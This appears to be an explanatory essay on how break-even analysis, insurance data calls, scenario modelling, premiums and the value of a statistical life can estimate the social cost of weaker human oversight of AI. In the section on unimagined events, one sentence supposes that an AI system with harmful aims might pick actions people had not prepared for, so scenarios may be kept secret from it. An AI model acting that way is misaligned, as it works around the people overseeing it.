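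When an estimate needs a mean, the analyst can calculate it under several stated caps on total harm. The cap should reflect how much harm outsiders could suffer, which may be far more than the firm could pay. For an agency that serves 400,000 people, a cap of $50,000 of harm per person gives $20bn. Someone who thinks a failure could spread to other agencies can choose a higher cap and see how much the mean changes.

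Break-even analysis avoids the need to estimate the probability of a disaster. It asks how likely the disaster would have to be for a check to be worth its cost. Suppose a check costs $5m a year and halves the chance of a $10bn loss to outsiders. If the yearly chance without the check is p, the check prevents an expected loss of

½ × p × $10bn = $5bn × p

The check costs $5m and pays for itself on this loss alone if the yearly chance of the loss is at least 1 in 1,000.

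| Change to the example | Yearly chance needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| The check prevents a fifth of such disasters instead of half | 1 in 400 |
| The loss is $100bn | 1 in 10,000 |
| The check also prevents $3m a year of smaller outside losses | 1 in 2,500 |
| The firm decides, and would have to pay only 5% of the loss | 1 in 50 |

The last row shows the external cost in another form. If the yearly chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50, the check benefits society but loses the firm money. This would be true even under full liability if the firm could pay at most $500m towards a $10bn loss.

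The method also works for a range of losses. Suppose each serious failure costs outsiders at least $1m, the exponent is 0.9 and the check halves the number of failures. With a cap of $1bn, the mean loss is $9m, and the $5m check breaks even if there would be about 1.1 failures a year without it. With a cap of $1tn, the mean is $27m, and the check breaks even at one failure every 2.7 years. A firm that expects two failures a year should keep the check under either cap, so it doesn't need to know which cap is right.

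For a single large disaster, somebody still has to judge whether the chance is above or below 1 in 1,000, and past experience may not be enough to tell. If 100 similar systems each ran for ten years, and each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster every year, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no disasters in those 1,000 combined years. If all 100 systems used the same AI model and could fail only together, a record without disasters would be even weaker evidence, as it was for the regulator in the 100-firm example.

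## Estimates from imagined disasters and insurance prices

Break-even analysis still requires someone to judge how much a disaster would cost and whether its yearly chance is nearer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Insurers routinely make such judgements, even about events that have never happened. They can estimate what an imagined disaster would cost them, and they must decide whether to cover it and what to charge.

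### Why AI has no usable loss record

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, which show how often a type of loss happens and how much it costs on average. For AI, nobody has reliable figures for either.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists AI losses ranging from C$812 for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5bn for a copyright settlement by the AI company Anthropic, and concludes that AI has no stable average loss. But these are different risks, and insurers could learn the average cost of chatbot errors without knowing the average for AI as a whole.

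To do that, insurers would have to sort their claims by cause, which is harder than it sounds. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a legal citation invented by AI may look like professional negligence, and a fake video of an executive may look like ordinary crime. If an insurer records only "negligence", nobody can pick out the AI cases later.

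Insurers also don't know how many of their customers use AI, or for what. CSIS cites a count of 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55% in a year. If the use of AI grew by more than 55%, incidents became rarer per deployment, but the count doesn't include how much use grew.

CSIS wants the US standards agency, NIST, to run a national incident database. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily, in return for confidentiality and some legal protection, as American pilots have done since 1976. They would have to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. To help estimate the cost of weaker oversight, the database would also need to record the number of deployments and whether a person had checked the output. Otherwise, even with a complete record of losses, researchers couldn't tell whether missing checks or unreliable models had caused them.

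### The terrorism data call

American insurers had a similar gap in their records after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and began to exclude terrorism from business policies. In 2002 Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which requires insurers to offer this cover and has the government share very large losses. Since 2016 the Treasury has run a yearly "data call", in which insurers estimate what an imagined attack would cost them. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI.

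U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes an imagined attack in which terrorists hijack a cargo jet and blow it up over Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The explosion hits eleven of them and an electricity substation. Insurers must assume 100% property damage within 100 metres, 50% between 100 and 300 metres, and 25% between 300 and 500 metres. At the same time, malware disables a large cloud provider across the United States. Its services return a quarter at a time, after 18, 36, 72 and 168 hours, so the average service is down for 73.5 hours.

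Each insurer then adds up its own cover for buildings and workers in the blast zone and for businesses that would lose income without cloud computing. It also divides the loss among its customers (through their deductibles), itself, its reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and the government.

An insurer's deductible under the programme is 20% of its eligible premiums from the previous year, and the government pays 80% of losses above that. An insurer with $1bn in premiums and $700m in claims would pay the first $200m and a fifth of the remaining $500m, or $300m in total before any help from reinsurers. The government would pay the other $400m.

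Finally, a contractor combines the answers and gives the Treasury anonymous totals. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) puts the Ashburn losses at about $14.6bn. Insurers would bear roughly $5.6bn, reinsurers $4.1bn and the government $4.8bn. The government would recover 140% of its payment, or about $6.8bn, through surcharges on all commercial policyholders, including businesses with no connection to the attack.

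About $12.9bn of the total comes from cyber policies and $1.6bn from damaged property and injured or dead workers. The total therefore depends mostly on how long the cloud is down, a length of time the Treasury chose. If recovery took twice as long and cyber claims doubled, the total would be about $27bn.

Adding the answers together may also overstate the loss, because the Treasury told each insurer to choose the cloud provider whose failure would cost it most. Suppose one insurer would lose $3bn if provider A failed and $1bn if provider B failed, and another insurer would lose the reverse. Each reports $3bn, for a total of $6bn, but the failure of either provider alone would cost the two insurers $4bn.

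On the other hand, the $14.6bn leaves out uninsured losses, customers' deductibles, legal liability and the losses of small insurers, which don't have to answer the question. It values deaths at what workers' compensation policies would pay, which may be far below the value economists put on a life. As an estimate of harm to society, it could be too high or too low.

The data call collects estimates of what the attack would cost, but not of how likely it is. This omission matters even more for larger disasters. In a separate exercise, U.S. Treasury officials modelled attacks on commercial nuclear power plants. According to Carpenter and colleagues, total losses exceeded $240bn in one case with a significant release of radioactive material. The expected loss from such an attack is $24m a year if its yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, but $240,000 a year if the chance is 1 in a million.

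Neither scenario involves weaker oversight of AI. Researchers could estimate its effect by writing two versions of the same disaster. Suppose an AI agent makes a faulty change at a cloud provider. In one version an engineer notices and reverses it within an hour, and in the other nobody reviews it for three days. If insurers put the losses at $1bn and $13bn, a successful check saves $12bn. If the faulty change has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and the engineer has a 60% chance of noticing it, the check is worth $7.2m a year.

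### Observed, imagined and unimagined events

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of exercise into a mathematical model for AI. It sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has thought of. Writing a new scenario moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one, where underwriters (insurance staff who assess risks) can estimate its frequency and cost.

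The model treats the total loss over a period as a sum of random losses:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

N is the number of catastrophes, which is itself random, and each Z is the size of one loss. If catastrophes happen λ (lambda) times a year on average and the average loss is ξ (xi), the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. The estimate adds the observed and imagined groups:

expected loss = λξ (observed) + λξ (imagined)

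Suppose AI failures of a familiar kind happen twice a year and cost $50m each, for an expected loss of $100m a year. A team then imagines a shared failure that would cost $20bn, and underwriters put its chance at 1 in 100 a year. This adds $200m to the expected annual loss, for a total of $300m. An analyst who uses only past events would estimate $100m, and one who makes a rough allowance for a quarter of the imagined risk would estimate $150m.

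Carpenter and colleagues call the shortfall the bias of the analyst who doesn't speculate. But they measure it against the estimate that includes the scenarios, which could itself be wrong. If the true annual chance of the $20bn failure is 1 in 10,000, it adds only $2m a year, and the analyst who ignored it was almost exactly right. The model shows how much a scenario changes the estimate, but not whether the change makes it more accurate.

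The model also assumes the average loss is finite, so it doesn't settle the dispute about infinite means and caps. It allows for the paired scenarios described above, because some of its stories contain a step where a different action would have reduced the loss.

### Separating the writers from the underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues recommend having different people write and price the scenarios. A good scenario is detailed and coherent, which can make it seem more likely than it is. Underwriters who did not help write it find it easier to be sceptical.

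Suppose a $10bn disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $10m a year. An anxious writer then turns it into a $1tn disaster. If the underwriters keep the old probability, the expected loss rises to $1bn a year. If they give the larger disaster a chance of only 1 in a million, the expected loss falls to $1m. Separating the writers from the underwriters therefore helps only if the underwriters lower the probability enough as the stories become more extreme.

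The model assumes they can do this. Carpenter and colleagues also consider the case where the underwriters are as anxious as the writers. An inflated estimate could then lead a regulator to delay or ban AI without good reason.

The terrorism programme is only partial evidence for the idea. Officials write the scenario and insurers separately estimate the losses, but the insurers don't estimate how likely the scenario is. In their 2026 essay, Carpenter and colleagues argue that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears about AI by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. That may be right, but it depends on insurers judging probabilities, which the programme's data call doesn't require.

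Underwriters should also be independent of one another. The risk-analysis firm Moody's is developing a tool for assigning losses in the terrorism exercise. If most insurers used the same tool for AI, hundreds of estimates could contain the same mistake, much as AI reviewers on a panel share mistakes.

### Unimagined events and guessed probabilities

Scenarios leave out whatever nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues accept this, but argue that even a biased group of writers improves the estimate if it keeps producing new scenarios. They suggest using varied teams and auditing how those teams work.

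This is a fair defence of trying, but we can't tell from it how much risk remains. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that analysts who have many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what they have missed. An AI system with harmful aims might also choose actions that people had not prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret from such systems, although this would make the scenarios harder for outside experts to check.

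Another objection is that the probabilities may be little more than guesses. In the model, errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, so they add noise to the result but don't bias it. Carpenter and colleagues also argue that scenarios are useful even with noisy estimates, because they prompt people to plan countermeasures.

The second reply is stronger than the first. Suppose three underwriters put the yearly chance of a $20bn disaster at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The expected yearly losses are then $200m, $20m and $2m. Their average is $74m, nearly all of it from the highest guess. If the middle underwriter is right, the average is almost four times too high. Reporting a range from $2m to $200m would be more honest, and the company could still learn from the scenario that it needs a backup supplier.

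In their 2026 essay, Carpenter and colleagues note that many people thought terrorism was uninsurable in late 2001, yet a market for it now exists. They add that the government programme supporting this market costs only $4m to $7m a year to run, so trying something similar for AI would be cheap. But the market depends on the government's promise to share the largest losses. It shows that insurers can offer cover without knowing the probability of an attack, which is encouraging for AI insurance but less so for estimating the probability of an AI disaster.

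### What premiums, limits and exclusions reveal

An insurance premium covers expected claims, the insurer's running costs and a return on the money it holds for years when claims are unusually high. Suppose a firm pays $500,000 a year for liability insurance on its AI system, and 60% of that covers expected claims. The insurer then expects to pay $300,000 a year for harm to other people.

A liability insurance premium roughly measures the part of the harm to others that the law already makes the firm pay for. It leaves out the cost that is still external, which is harm that never leads to a claim, falls under an exclusion or exceeds the policy's limit. Premiums for cover against a firm's own losses, such as lost sales, don't measure external cost at all.

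Limits are a particular problem when the worst losses are very large. According to CSIS, specialist AI policies pay at most $25m to $50m per customer. In the earlier example with a tail exponent of 0.9, raising the largest possible loss from $1bn to $1tn tripled the average loss, from $9m to $27m. With a $50m limit, the insurer's average payment would rise only from about $5.7m to $5.8m, so premiums for such policies barely reflect the largest disasters.

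AI developers have higher insurance limits, but also larger potential losses. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300m for emerging AI risks, and says Anthropic is paying its $1.5bn copyright settlement from its own funds. Contracts move some of the remaining risk to customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A customer that paid $200,000 in that period and then lost $20m could recover at most 1% of the loss, though claims over intellectual property have separate protection.

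Exclusions are harder to interpret because they have no price. CSIS reports that US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. An insurer may exclude AI because it expects huge losses, because it can't estimate them, or because it wants to sell AI cover separately, as insurers did with cyber risk. AIG requested an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it.

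Insurers have also only partly withdrawn from covering AI risks. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) cites an August Reuters report that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their cyber policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers were starting to cover some risks explicitly and excluding others. Their count of covered risks is an upper limit because they worked from public descriptions, and the actual contracts may cover less than those descriptions suggest.

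Insurers do not yet price most AI risk separately. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) reports that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may fall under ordinary policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude it. A firm can therefore remove its human reviewers without any immediate change in its premium.

An exclusion can raise or lower the external cost. A firm without insurance has more of its own money at stake, so it may keep its reviewers. But if it does cause harm, it may be unable to compensate its victims. For a small firm with few assets, the second effect probably matters more.

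A discount for human oversight would be more informative than the premium. Suppose an insurer charges $500,000 for a policy without human review and $400,000 for the same policy with it. If 60% of each premium covers expected claims, the insurer thinks review prevents $60,000 a year in covered losses. Some of the discount might reflect other differences, since firms that keep reviewers may also be more careful in general. Insurers are beginning to collect the information needed to set such discounts. Beazley's underwriters ask about AI governance, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents, requires certification with quarterly tests.

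### Whether insurers can price losses that arrive together

In a plan published by GovAI, an AI policy research centre, Trout and colleagues argue that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030. To do so, the industry would need to share incident data, build models of catastrophes, agree on safety standards and monitor policyholders. CSIS also reports that two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think worries about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that insurance policies already pay some AI claims, and expect a market to develop as it did for cyber risk.

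Others argue that better data won't solve the problem of accumulated losses. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Leung and colleagues consider dependence on a few AI models the clearest new limit on what insurers can cover. Other problems, such as deliberate wrongdoing by the customer, are familiar from older kinds of insurance.

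Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a $25m limit and a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a full claim. The expected claim is $25,000 per customer a year. If failures are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims in a typical year, or $250m. If all the customers depend on one model and fail together, it usually pays nothing, but once in 1,000 years on average it owes $250bn.

To guarantee that payment, the insurer would have to keep $250bn available. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the cost is $12.5bn, or $1.25m per customer. This is 50 times the expected claim, and few customers would pay it.

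The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different things. Better data could help insurers estimate the expected loss by showing whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 5,000, but they would still need the $250bn to pay claims. A high price, or no offer at all, may mean that the losses would happen at once rather than that the expected loss is large.

Trout and colleagues recognise this limit and propose separate arrangements for the most extreme AI risks, such as a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds (which pass losses to investors) and government support. CSIS describes a version in which private insurance covers about $500m, an industry fund covers losses up to the low tens of billions, and the government backs both.

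Government support would make prices a worse guide to expected loss, because buyers would not pay in advance for the government's share of losses. Since 2003, terrorism cover has cost 1% to 2% of premiums in the eligible types of insurance. Treasury officials think prices would probably be higher without the government programme, at least for workers' compensation.

Both sides also have interests in the outcome. AIUC sells AI insurance and helped to produce the plan by Trout and colleagues. The CSIS study recommends having licensed bodies verify AI systems. Its sponsor, Fathom, is a non-profit that developed this idea.

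Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen take a middle position in a November 2026 study. According to Cueto, they sort AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. The last column of the table applies the points above about insurance prices to each zone.

| Zone | Type of AI risk | What a price is likely to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited losses that people understand | The expected cost of covered claims, once there are enough of them |
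| 2 | Identifiable causes that can affect many companies at once | Mainly the cost of holding enough money |
| 3 | Errors that are hard to understand, with unclear liability | Little, because victims may never win a claim |
| 4 | Systemic risks whose scale and causes are hardly knowable in advance | Almost nothing |

The researchers interviewed 50 people, 36 of them Zurich executives, so the zones reflect informed opinion and don't include loss estimates. They suggest treating higher premiums, lower limits and new exclusions as early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable. But insurers could also make these changes because they have less money to risk. The researchers also make the useful point that risks can move between zones as controls and recovery improve. Weaker oversight could move a risk the other way, for example from the first zone to the third if nobody left at the firm can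 explain the system's decisions.

### Valuing a risk of death

Insurance prices can't help us value a disaster that kills a large part of the population, because few people would be left to make or pay claims. Economists instead start from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10m to prevent one expected death. Economists call this $10m the value of a statistical life.

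The economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this value to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* At $10m per statistical life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. The total for 340 million Americans is $34tn. This estimate counts only the value people place on their own survival and leaves out future generations.

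The $100,000 figure assumes that people would pay 100 times as much to remove a 1% risk as a 0.01% risk, which becomes doubtful when the payment approaches a year's income. Weitzman's formula, with his λ of 100, gives about the same answer for small risks but half as much for a 1% risk. Under the formula, someone who consumes $100,000 a year would give up about 1% of it, or $1,000, to remove a 0.01% risk, and 50%, or $50,000, to remove a 1% risk.

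A much larger uncertainty appears when somebody tries to charge this value to weakened oversight. The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. Counting all of it as the cost of weaker oversight would assume that good oversight would reduce the risk from 1% to zero. The cost of weaker oversight depends on how much it raises the risk:

| Risk of death with good oversight | Risk with weaker oversight | Cost per person |
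|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | $100,000 |
| 0.9% | 1% | $10,000 |
| 0.999% | 1% | $100 |
| 1% | 1% | 0 |

The total risk with weaker oversight is 1% in every row, so a better estimate of it would not help to choose between the rows. Surveyed experts would have to estimate the risk twice, once with good oversight and once without, and they would have little evidence for the difference.

The effect of a single organisation is even harder to estimate. If one AI developer dropped an oversight check and raised every American's risk of death by one in a billion, the cost would be one cent per person, or $3.4m in total. That might be more than the check costs, but no known test could detect such a small change in risk.
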